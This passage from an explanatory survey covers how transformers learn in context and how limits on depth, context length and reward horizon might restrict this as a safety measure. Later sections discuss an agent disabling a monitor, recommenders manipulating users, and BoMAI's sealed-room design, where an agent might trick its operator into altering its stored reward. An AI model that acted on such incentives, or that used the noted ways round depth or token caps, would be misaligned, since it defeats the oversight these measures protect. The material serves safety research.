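Different algorithms can give the same predictions, so Akyürek and colleagues also trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from a network's activations. The sum of each input times its outcome, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need, became readable at about layer 7, and the fitted weights at about layer 12. A step-by-step calculation would produce them in this order, but the network does not necessarily use a quantity just because a probe can read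 it.

None of this shows that language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that the regression networks were trained only on sequences of examples, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-made construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also divides the step size by the number of examples, with no account of how a model would obtain that number.

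A gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever order they come in, but LLaMA-7B's answers to a news classification task changed when the researchers rearranged the eight examples in the prompt. This rules out an exact equivalence between the model's learning from the prompt and that kind of gradient descent. Language models may still refine an estimate from layer to layer in some rougher way, and a depth limit would restrict any such method.

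### Finding and copying an earlier pattern

Much in-context learning requires no fitting. If "Ms Okafor" appears in a text and "Ms" later appears again, "Okafor" is a good guess for what comes next. An induction head is an attention circuit that makes this kind of guess by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. Researchers at Anthropic found such circuits throughout transformer language models in 2021 and 2022.

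The circuit normally takes two layers. The first adds the identity of the preceding token to each token's representation, so the representation of "Okafor" records that it came after "Ms". At the latest "Ms", the second layer looks up a token that came after "Ms", which is "Okafor", and copies it. A single layer cannot easily do this, because it would have to select "Okafor" by its preceding token before that information had been added to the representation of "Okafor".

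Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a proof. They consider strings such as

$$0\; f_1\; 0\; f_2\; ?\; f_3\; 0\; f_4\; ?$$

where each $f$ is an arbitrary bit. The correct prediction is the bit that followed the earlier question mark, here $f_3$. In a single layer, the weight on each bit depends on the bit itself and its position, but not on its neighbour. The bits' combined contribution is therefore the same wherever the earlier question mark stands. Since any bit might be the answer, that contribution has to preserve all of them. The number of attention heads, times the width, times the numerical precision must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the string. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and the precision grows only with the logarithm of the length.

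The extra layer is needed to join neighbouring tokens, since attention can search a long list in one layer. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, study a task in which the last token gives the position of the bit to retrieve. One small softmax attention layer can do this, but small recurrent networks cannot with any fixed number of layers, because their memory is too small.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers can match as many of the last tokens as the task requires, rather than only one.

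In training, these circuits tend to appear suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that a two-layer network's error fell abruptly just as its induction circuit formed. When the researchers blocked the first layer's direct path to the output but kept its input to the second layer, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The first layer was therefore useful only because it prepared information for the second.

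### Following a chain of lookups

Some questions need several lookups in a row, each starting from the result of the previous one. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) call this the k-hop task, where $k$ is the number of lookups. Their example is the string *baebcabebdea*. It ends in *a*, and the previous *a* was followed by *b*, so the one-hop answer is *b*. The second hop goes from that *b* to the previous *b*, which was followed by *c*, so the two-hop answer is *c*.

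It looks as though $k$ hops should take at least $k$ layers, but a transformer needs only

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The saving is possible because every position in the string can work at the same time. After two layers, each position has found where its own one-hop search ends. In the third layer, it reads the result stored at that place, and so learns where two hops lead. In the fourth, it reads the two-hop result stored two hops away, which gives four. Each further layer doubles the distance.

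Trained networks followed the same rule. Sanford and colleagues tested them on strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with up to 16 hops. Four-layer networks managed up to four hops, five-layer networks up to eight, and six-layer networks all 16. The networks' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results in the construction.

The argument that fewer layers would not be enough depends on a conjecture about networks of computers with limited memory. The conjecture is that to tell one ring of points from two rings half its size, the computers need a number of rounds of messages that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of points. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) still treats the conjecture as unproved.

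The doubling trick also depends on where the information is. Kozachinskiy and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Chen and others that small transformers need $k$ layers for a variant of the task if each token can read only earlier ones, as in most language models. Transformers that can read in both directions still need only about $\log k$. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues, found that when the facts are in the weights instead of the context, the number of layers had to grow in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data had to grow exponentially. A likely reason is that the network cannot prepare all the lookups in parallel when the facts are not in the context.

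Large language models have dozens of layers, but they manage far fewer hops than the logarithmic formula allows. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lookup tables and had it answer without writing out any reasoning. With the problem and tables repeated in the prompt, it was perfect at two and three hops and more than 75% accurate at four. The formula describes what some setting of the weights could do, but ordinary training evidently does not find that setting. Removing a few layers from the model might therefore have a small or large effect on its lookups, depending on which layers they pass through.

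### When an early finding determines what to look for next

A deep network usually has more parameters than a shallow one and passes more information between tokens, so if it performs better, the extra successive steps may not be the reason. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, compared shallow and deep transformers while holding the total information exchanged fixed.

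In their networks, each layer shares information by averaging $d$ numbers over all the examples in the context, so a network with $L$ layers gathers $M = dL$ numbers in one pass. When $M = 8$, a one-layer network gathers all eight numbers at once, so its choice of numbers can't depend on any of the results. An eight-layer network gathers them one at a time, so each result can influence what it gathers next.

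The task was regression again, with a hidden vector $\theta$ for each context. Each number that the network gathers amounts to a noisy measurement of $\theta$ in one direction $w$:

$$\varphi = w^\top(\theta + \xi)$$

The noise $\xi$ comes from the examples, is the same in every layer, and has variance $\tau^2$ in each direction. The network's gain from depth depends on the prior, the distribution from which the researchers drew $\theta$.

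#### Gaussian priors

Suppose first that $\theta$ comes from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. If its component in the measured direction has variance $\lambda$, and is independent of the others, the uncertainty that remains after one measurement is

$$\frac{\lambda \tau^2}{\lambda + \tau^2}$$

The result of the measurement does not appear in this formula. High and low readings lead to different estimates but leave the same uncertainty, so the reading does not affect what to measure next. The best plan is to measure the directions with the greatest variance, and a one-layer network can choose them all beforehand, so adding layers does not help.

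This assumes that the inputs have the same spread in every context. Raj and Reddy cite work by Bordelon and others showing that depth does help when the spread varies, and the earlier two-point example suggests why. With inputs of 1 and 2, a step size of 0.2 reaches the correct weight of 2 in a single layer. With inputs of 2 and 4, and outcomes of 4 and 8, the same step overshoots to 8. A step size of 0.05 reaches 2 in one layer with the larger inputs, but takes eight layers to reach 1.8 with the smaller ones. A deep network can use the smaller step for both sets of inputs.

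#### Tree-like priors

Raj and Reddy then built a prior for which the order of measurements matters. They used a binary tree that branches eight times, which gives 255 branching points and 256 endpoints, and assigned each branching point its own component of $\theta$. To produce a context, they picked an endpoint at random and followed the path to it from the top. Each component on the path was positive or negative depending on which way the path turned, and all the others were zero. Components lower down were smaller in magnitude, so the first turns mattered most.

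The sign of the top component shows which of the two branching points below it is on the path, so a network that measures one component per layer can follow the path downward. With the researchers' settings, each turn it identifies roughly halves the remaining error.

A one-layer network has no information about where the path will go, so measuring components separately takes $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ measurements to be sure of covering the first three turns. It can use fewer measurements by measuring the sum of all the components at each level, since only one of them is not zero. But the sum also includes the noise from every component. At the fourth level, the component on the path has a size of 0.25. Measured alone, it comes with noise of 0.1, which is usually small enough to read its sign. The sum of all eight components has noise of 0.28, which hides the signal. Raj and Reddy estimate that noise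 stops the summing plan after about 2.8 levels and the step-by-step plan after about 5.6.

#### What the trained networks did

They trained three kinds of network with the same budget $M$. The first had $M$ layers that gathered one number each, with feedforward blocks between them. The other two gathered all $M$ numbers in a single layer, one with feedforward blocks and one without. With the Gaussian prior, all three did about equally well. With the tree prior, the one-layer network without feedforward blocks did worst. The one-layer network with feedforward blocks matched the best plan Raj and Reddy could find for measurements chosen in advance, and the deep network beat that plan once the budget exceeded about three measurements.

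The deep network's advantage probably does not come from the extra parameters in its additional feedforward blocks. The one-layer network had reached the estimated limit for choosing everything in advance, and more parameters would not change that limit. The estimate is uncertain because the search for the best advance plan covered only a restricted set of directions. The deep network also did worse than following the path one turn at a time, and neither longer contexts nor larger feedforward blocks closed that gap.

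#### The patching experiments

A lower error does not prove that the network used its early measurements to choose later ones. Raj and Reddy tested whether an eight-layer network did this. Its feedforward blocks produce keys that determine what each layer measures. They ran the network on a donor context and recorded all its keys, then ran it on a target context with a different endpoint and replaced its keys with the donor's from a chosen layer onward. If the network made the same measurements in every context, the replacement would change little.

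The error rose sharply when the two paths separated near the top of the tree and the replacement began in an early layer, because the network then measured components on the wrong branch. The error barely changed when the endpoints were close together or the replacement began late. Keys from another context with the same endpoint did no harm. This is strong evidence that the results of the network's early measurements determined what it measured later.

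Raj and Reddy repeated the patching in a more conventional linear attention transformer and got a similar pattern. Depth also helped in ordinary softmax transformers, but the comparison is looser because softmax attention can retrieve a different summary for each question and so is not bound by the fixed budget. All of these networks were small, and the researchers designed the tree to reward adaptive measurement. How often real tasks have this structure is unknown, but many problems narrow in stages. For example, a mechanic who finds that an engine gets no fuel will check the pump next rather than the spark plugs.

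### What a depth limit would remove

A strict depth limit would mainly prevent this kind of adaptive inference within a single pass, along with long chains of lookups. In Sanford and colleagues' task, each layer removed halves the number of hops a network can complete, so cutting it from six layers to three leaves at most three hops.

Simple learning from examples would still be possible under a limit on depth. One layer can take a gradient step, and it can add up the wins and losses on each arm of a bandit if every action arrives together with its reward. Two layers are enough for an agent to learn that a certain message tends to come before an interruption. When the message appears again, an induction head can find the earlier occurrence and predict that the same thing will follow. Almost all useful language models need at least two layers.

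The limit also applies only to one pass. An agent that carries results forward can spread an adaptive search over several steps, much as the Sokoban network gained time to plan by walking in circles. Writing out intermediate results has the same effect. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can follow $k$ hops if it writes down about $k$ steps, and that it needs at least $k$ steps unless it is very large. A cap on layers therefore pushes long calculations into the text, where people can read them. This is why some safety proposals limit opaque serial depth, the number of serial steps between readable outputs.

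## Context length: how much history trial-and-error learning needs

A transformer without added memory can learn only from past attempts that still fit in its context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested how long that context has to be.

### Learning from records of learning

Their method, Algorithm Distillation, starts with ordinary reinforcement learning agents. Each agent learns one task by adjusting its weights, and the researchers record its observations, actions and rewards from its first clumsy attempts until it is skilled. They then train a transformer on thousands of these learning histories to predict each action from what came before it. The loss is

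$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the transformer's weights, $n$ is the task, $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far, $o_t$ is the current observation and $a_t$ is the action that the original agent took. Nothing in this formula tells the transformer to earn rewards. It only has to imitate, but the agents it imitates are getting better.

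The researchers then froze the weights and gave the transformer new tasks, starting with an empty context that filled up with its own actions and their results. In Dark Room, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid, and it observes only its own coordinates. In Dark Key-to-Door, it has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The key and the door can each be in any of 81 places, which makes 6,561 possible tasks, and training included fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer improved from one episode to the next in both environments and in a three-dimensional maze, and it needed less experience than the agents it had learned from.

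A formula from Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, helps explain why a short context would prevent this. They show that an ideal predictor chooses its actions according to

$$P(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\, P(a_t \mid x_t, M)$$

where $M$ is a possible task and $x_t$ is the history. The first factor is the probability of each task given that history, and the second is what the original agent would do in that task. Suppose that the transformer can see only a few steps from the middle of an episode, with no reward among them. Its main evidence about the goal is then the way the agent has been moving. If the agent was skilled and heading straight for the goal, the best prediction is that it will keep going. If it was a beginner wandering about, the best prediction is more wandering. In a new task the transformer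 sees its own steps, so it begins by wandering and has little reason to stop.

If the context includes earlier episodes, it also shows where the agent was when it received a reward. The original agents returned to those places more often as they learned. To predict their actions well, the transformer has to use the earlier rewards to work out better behaviour than its context shows.

A long context is not enough by itself. Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer, with the same multi-episode contexts, only on records of fully trained agents. It failed to learn in most of the new tasks because the records contained no exploration. In another test, in Dark Room, they started this transformer and the one trained on learning histories with a recording of a partly trained agent's play. The first stayed at about that agent's level, while the second kept improving until it was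 nearly optimal.

The variety of training tasks also matters. With 18 or fewer tasks, the transformer did not improve at all on new versions of Dark Key-to-Door. It did best with 1,212 or more. This resembles the task-diversity thresholds in regression.

### How many episodes it takes

Laskin and colleagues trained several transformers that differed only in context length. The first signs of learning appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

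The paper gives the task as Dark Room in the main text but as Dark Key-to-Door in the graph's caption. The caption is probably right. Elsewhere the paper describes a context that fills up after 200 steps in a task with 50-step episodes, and *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) also gives the original result's context length as 200 steps. Four episodes take 200 steps in Dark Key-to-Door but only 80 in Dark Room.

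Each step takes three tokens, one each for the observation, the action and the reward. The table shows what contexts of different lengths would contain in Dark Key-to-Door if every episode lasted the full 50 steps. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs, shown in the last column, grows with the square of the context length.

| Context in steps | Tokens | Episodes | Steps from earlier episodes in view at the 25th move | Relative cost of attention |
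|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 150 | 1 | 26 | 6 |
| 100 | 300 | 2 | 76 | 25 |
| 200 | 600 | 4 | 176 | 100 |

This arithmetic suggests why a context of one episode, or 50 steps, is only just enough. Suppose the agent finds the key on its 10th step. That step stays in the context for the first ten moves of the next episode. The agent starts from a random square, about six moves from the key on average, so it can usually get there in time. But if it then finds the key on the 4th step of that episode, it has only four moves to use this information in the following episode. As the agent gets better at finding the key, the discovery drops out of the context earlier in the next episode. A 100-step context avoids the problem because it holds the whole previous episode throughout the next.

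A longer context also helps an agent that hasn't found anything yet. In 50 steps, an agent can rule out at most about 50 of the 81 squares, so if it remembers only one episode, it may search the same squares again.

The number of tokens needed therefore depends on episode length. Some Atari games last thousands of steps. Four episodes of 1,000 steps would take 12,000 tokens, and attention would need 400 times as much computation as with 600 tokens. Earlier transformers trained on Atari had contexts of only 10 to 17 steps, which Laskin and colleagues think is probably why nobody had observed this kind of learning in them. A language model's attempts are much wordier, so a context that could hold ten 1,000-step episodes in this format limited Lin and colleagues to three attempts per game.

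For the same reason, a cap measured in tokens is easy to weaken by accident. Beaussant and Mounsif packed each step into one token instead of three, mainly to save computation. In that format, 600 tokens would hold twelve episodes of Dark Key-to-Door.

The number of episodes is also only a rough guide, because the context must contain enough improvement for the transformer to detect. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2024) examined this with artificial learning histories, made by having a reasonably good agent act at random at first and gradually reducing the randomness. The transformer had a context of about four episodes and learned best when the improvement was spread over 2,000 episodes, so that the context covered about one five-hundredth of the history. It did worse with 200 episodes, probably because the agent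 stopped exploring too soon, and with 4,000 or 10,000, where the improvement was harder to detect. Zisman and colleagues suggest that short contexts make slow improvement especially hard to detect, but they did not vary the context length to test this.

Laskin and colleagues fit more improvement into the same context length by keeping only every tenth episode of each training history. Four episodes in the context then spanned about forty episodes of training. The resulting transformer learned much faster than the original agent.

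### Compressing the history

Ma and colleagues' method, Recurrent Algorithm Distillation, gives the transformer a small memory for what no longer fits in its context. The transformer reads recent steps in full, along with a fixed number of memory tokens. When the space for recent steps fills up, a second transformer compresses them, together with the old memory, into a candidate memory $c$. The system then updates its memory $z$ by

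$$z \leftarrow (1-g)\odot z + g \odot (c + \delta)$$

where $g$ is a set of learned gates between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each number to replace, $\delta$ is a learned correction, and $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. The system keeps the last few steps in full, discards the rest and carries on. The memory never gets bigger, but information from the first episode can in principle survive indefinitely.

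The researchers compared this with ordinary Algorithm Distillation on a bandit task, the two grid worlds and Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks with 100-step episodes.

| Task | Original context, tokens | Compressed version, tokens | Most recent steps it can hold in full | Computation per action compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a delay | 900 | 165 | 50 | 16% |
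| Dark Room | 240 | 90 | 25 | 19% |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 300 | 216 | 52 | 42% |
| Meta-World | 1,200 | 300 | 80 | 7% |

The compressed version earned more reward than the original in both grid worlds and generally matched or beat it on the robot tasks. In Meta-World, it never had a full 100-step episode in uncompressed form, because it kept at most 80 recent steps and each compression cut them to 20. The comparison was not quite even, since in the grid worlds and Meta-World the researchers trained the compressed version for twice as many steps and trained its compressor beforehand.

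The bandit task shows most clearly what the memory does. An agent pulled arms 50 times, went through meaningless steps with no reward, then pulled the same arms another 50 times. Ma and colleagues trained all the networks with a delay of 50 steps. A transformer with a 150-token context holds exactly 50 steps, so by the end of the delay it had lost everything it had learned about the arms and had to explore again. A transformer with a 900-token context kept the information, and so did the compressed version.

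With delays of 100 and 200 steps, the 900-token transformer did much worse, while the compressed version still matched UCB, the hand-written algorithm that had produced the training data. The transformer's training histories were only 450 tokens long, so it had never learned to use the later positions in its context. The entire task fit in that context, since even with the longest delay it takes 300 steps, or exactly 900 tokens. The usable context can thus be shorter than the nominal one, and a compressed memory can last longer than either.

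Other kinds of memory can also replace a long context. Laskin and colleagues found that an LSTM could learn by Algorithm Distillation, though less well than a transformer. Newer recurrent networks have outperformed transformers. Beaussant and Mounsif found that Mamba beat a transformer of similar size on four simulated robot tasks, narrowly on two and by more on the other two. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) reports that recurrent networks scored considerably higher than a transformer in a version of Dark Room with 100-step episodes.

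In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two memories that work on different timescales. Within an episode, the agent's memory is a small model that adjusts its own parameters at every step. These parameters are part of the agent's state, because the system resets them at the start of each episode, while the weights from outer training stay fixed. At the end of an episode, the agent stores a single summary vector to look up later. After ten episodes of 100 steps, it has ten vectors to search instead of 1,000 steps. The agent succeeded more than half the time on kinds of robot tasks it had not trained on.

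A network can use context from further back than any single layer can attend, even without a separate memory. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) tested language models whose attention covered only the last 32 tokens in each layer. Their predictions kept improving with context up to about 100 tokens, because each layer attends to outputs of the layer below that already contain information from further back. They stopped improving beyond that point, while linear attention with a state of the same size kept improving over all 1,024 tokens in the test.

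A cap on context length therefore restricts trial-and-error learning only if the network has no other way to carry information between episodes, such as notes stored outside it. Compression has drawbacks. Ma and colleagues report that training through many memory updates is less stable, and *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) still describes long histories as an obstacle. Developers have a strong reason to solve the problem, because compression also makes agents cheaper to run.

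### Longer contexts can delay learning

So far, a longer context has made more learning possible. But it can also make inner learning appear later in outer training, because the network has to learn which part of the context matters.

Nguyen and Reddy worked out the size of this effect for their one-layer transformer, which labels an item by finding the same item among $N$ labelled examples. At the start of training, attention is spread almost evenly, so the matching example gets only about $1/N$ of it and barely affects the answer. Training therefore gets only a weak signal that attending to this example would help. Let $\beta$ be how strongly attention favours a match and $w$ be how much the copied label influences the answer. Early in training, they change at the rates

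$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how much the rest of the network has memorized. Both rates are proportional to $1/N$, so doubling the number of examples doubles the time it takes to learn to copy. When the network cannot memorize the labels, this time is approximately

$$t \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\, N e^{-\beta_0}$$

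in arbitrary units, where $\beta_0$ is the value of $\beta$ before training. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 100 networks at each of several context lengths, and the median time did rise in proportion to $N$.

A longer context slows learning to copy but not memorizing, so a network becomes more likely to memorize. The number of different items needed for the network to copy instead grew roughly as $N^{1.41}$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the context, so doubling the context multiplies this threshold by about 2.7. With 100 examples, the threshold was about 10,000 items, which implies about 27,000 with 200. A network trained on 15,000 items should therefore learn to copy with the shorter context but memorize with the longer one. In this case, shortening the context would encourage inner learning.

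Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar delay in a task that requires more than copying. Each example was a grid of coloured cells, written out row by row. A hidden rule, one of 256, determined each cell's colour from the three nearest cells in the row above. A four-layer transformer had to work out the rule from earlier rows to predict later ones. Because the 256 rules stayed the same throughout training, the transformer may have learned only to identify which one applied.

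The transformer learned easily with 16 narrow rows. As the researchers widened the rows, it went longer without progress before its loss suddenly fell. With rows of 512 cells, or 8,192 tokens, it had made no progress after 10,000 training steps. The rule was no more complicated, but the three relevant cells were harder to find among so many others. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the network's attention toward those cells, the initial delay shrank to about 100 steps at every width. This is strong evidence that finding the relevant cells was the main difficulty.

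The network struggled when there were very few rows, which the researchers attribute to a lack of evidence about the rule. Beyond a certain number, extra rows mostly made the relevant cells harder to find.

The same paper provides some evidence from Pythia, a family of small open language models. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at the same time as some attention heads learned which positions to attend to. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the previous saved version of the model, which lacked the ability, they recovered most of the improvement. However, they did not vary the context length in these models, and the largest had only 410 million parameters. They also caution that their grid task always requires attending to the same relative positions, and that circuits that search by content may behave differently. Nguyen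 and Reddy's result covers a simple case of search by content.

Ma and colleagues' bandit task with a 50-step delay shows both the benefit of a longer context and the extra training it needs. The transformer with a 150-token context improved fastest at first, then levelled off because its context was too short to retain the first set of pulls. The transformer with a 900-token context was still behind after 20,000 training updates, so a test at that point would have suggested that the short context was better for learning. It moved ahead after 25,000 to 30,000 updates and ended up much better. The compressed version was the slowest, needing about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance.

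A developer therefore cannot count on a long context that suppresses inner learning early in training to keep doing so. More training or a better order of training may overcome the delay. In the grid worlds and Meta-World, Ma and colleagues started mostly with histories that needed few compressions and gradually added longer ones, so the network could learn to use short histories before it had to handle long ones.

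## Isolating episodes so that training rewards only the short term

A developer can also restrict what training rewards, without limiting the network's size or memory. Short lifetimes led Lange and Sprekeler's agents to ignore things they could have found out, and some safety researchers have proposed short horizons as a precaution. An agent rewarded only for the present gains nothing from a plan whose benefits come later, such as disabling a monitor.

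But a short horizon can mean several things. The reward horizon is how long after an action rewards still affect the weight update for that action. The state horizon is how long information about the past survives in the network, its context or the surroundings it acts on. The selection horizon is the period over which developers, or an automatic process, compare models to decide which to keep. If a company trains a chatbot on ratings of single replies, the reward horizon is one reply, while the state horizon is at least the length of a conversation. If the company then keeps whichever version retained the most subscribers over three months, the selection horizon is three months.

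### A learner that can change its own inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when these horizons differ. A news recommender meant to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by making them more predictable, for example by driving away those with unusual tastes. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a learner's inputs caused by its own earlier outputs. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever doing so would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not come to act on it, beyond chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. One way to hide the incentive is to train the learner only on its immediate results.

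The researchers built two small tests of whether an incentive stays hidden. Neither test involves inner learning, because the learners have no memory and store everything they learn in their weights.

In the prediction test, a learner has to predict two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step. It receives no inputs, so its predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are simply two adjustable numbers. The targets follow

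$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1)$$

where $s$ is 0 if the learner's previous $\hat y_2$ was above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The best predictions for the present are 0 and 0, and this is the behaviour the researchers want. But a learner that predicts slightly more than 0.5 for $y_2$ makes the next $y_1$ exactly 0, which is easy to predict. Suppose that $\sigma^2 = 1$. A learner that always predicts 0 and 0 has an expected squared error of $1 + 1 = 2$ per step. One that always predicts 0 and 0.5 (or a hair above) has an error of $0 + 1.25 = 1.25$. It does worse on $y_2$ at every step, and makes up for it on $y_1$ at the next.

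The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives its reward.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always costs 1/2 now and adds 1 to the next reward. The agent's training counts only the present reward, so it should learn to defect. Its whole policy is a single number that sets the probability of each action. If it cooperates with probability $p$ at every step, its average reward is

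$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - 1)$$

The first $p$ comes from the previous action, which training treats as fixed. Training therefore responds only to the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}p$ and pushes $p$ down to 0. A process that compares agents by the rewards they receive responds to the whole expression, which is highest when $p = 1$.

Population-based training is such a process. It trains many learners at once. After each interval of $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Developers normally use it to find good settings. Krueger and colleagues scored each learner only on its result at the last step of the interval.

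The learners almost always passed both tests without population-based training, but large populations often failed with it, even though the reward and the loss were the same. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, failures were more common in larger populations and with shorter intervals between rounds of selection. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and when selection happens more often, there are more chances to copy it.

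Agents cooperated even when selection used only one step's reward ($T = 1$). Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and selection copies it over another agent. The copy takes the place of an agent that has just cooperated, so it too earns 1/2 by defecting. The original defector, having defected on the previous step, now earns −1/2, the lowest reward of the five, so selection copies the new defector over it. The cycle then repeats, with never more than two defectors, because each round of selection removes one as it adds another.

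The researchers used other algorithms to separate two possible causes of cooperation. When the outer process adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over $T$ steps, they cooperated only if $T$ was greater than 1, as expected if a longer selection horizon was the cause. The other possible cause is a correlation between an agent's present and previous actions, which needs no outer process. Q-learning, set to ignore future reward, averages the rewards that each action has brought and usually takes the action with the higher average. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and this lasted through runs of 50,000 steps. Defecting after repeated cooperation gives a reward of 1/2, which raises the average for defecting until the agent switches. Further defections then give −1/2, so the average falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. This happened only when the researchers started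 the agent with an invented memory of a bad defection and a previous action of cooperating. Even so, it shows that a reward horizon of one step may not be enough to produce short-term behaviour if the environment carries the effects of one action into the next step.

### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. An agent that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever agent arrives next. Cooperators therefore get less reward than their rivals, and selection removes them. There must be more learners than steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy before selection takes place. The copies must also not influence one another.

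In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to about the level seen without population-based training, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top of a user's page, that type of user became more interested in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty recommenders each had their own copy of this population, and selection favoured the most accurate ones every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the users change faster and their interests change more overall. Better recommenders might change their users more for unrelated reasons, so the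 researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Recommenders under selection caused more change than those without it above about 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy.

Swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed when selection was used. Without selection, it mainly made the recommenders learn worse. With twenty recommenders and an interval of ten, timing was not the problem. Krueger and colleagues point out that the copies begin with identical users but drift apart, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in the next, which explains the poorer learning. Users probably kept changing because every recommendation in this simulation changes someone's interests, whether or not the recommender benefits. Swapping can therefore remove the reward for changing users without stopping the change. Real platforms have the same difficulty, and they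 also lack identical populations of users to rotate their recommenders through.

### Sealing the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed isolating the environment itself. Its design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The agent chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. What it tells the operator could affect the outside world, but only after all of that episode's rewards were settled, so the agent would gain no reward from the effect.

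BoMAI's memory has no such limit. It keeps a record of every past episode and uses it to judge which of many world-models (programs that predict observations and rewards) is most likely to be true. It then uses that model to plan the next episode. Sometimes a human mentor chooses the actions for a whole episode instead, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's, and they expect it to be far higher. They call a world-model benign if, in it, the rewards of an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode caused. Their safety result is that the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign world-models approaches 1 as a penalty on memory use becomes more severe.

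The penalty is necessary because the agent could form a mistaken belief about where its reward comes from. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, the two beliefs fit the evidence equally well. An agent with the mistaken belief could see a benefit in tricking the operator into starting some process outside that would later alter the stored number. To make such beliefs unlikely, Cohen and colleagues give each world-model a starting weight proportional to

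$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of memory cells that the model may use to simulate events during an episode, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1/2$, a model that needs ten more cells than another gets about a thousandth of its weight.

The result depends on the assumption that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. The intuition is that simulating a room and the world outside takes more space than simulating the room alone. Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents on a public benchmark used more memory in larger environments, but that is weak support for a claim about every possible world-model. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. To meet this last assumption in practice, the agent would have to consider something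 like every computable world, so nobody can run BoMAI. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the result and says the design is not practical. Only informal arguments cover the time before the agent settles on benign models.

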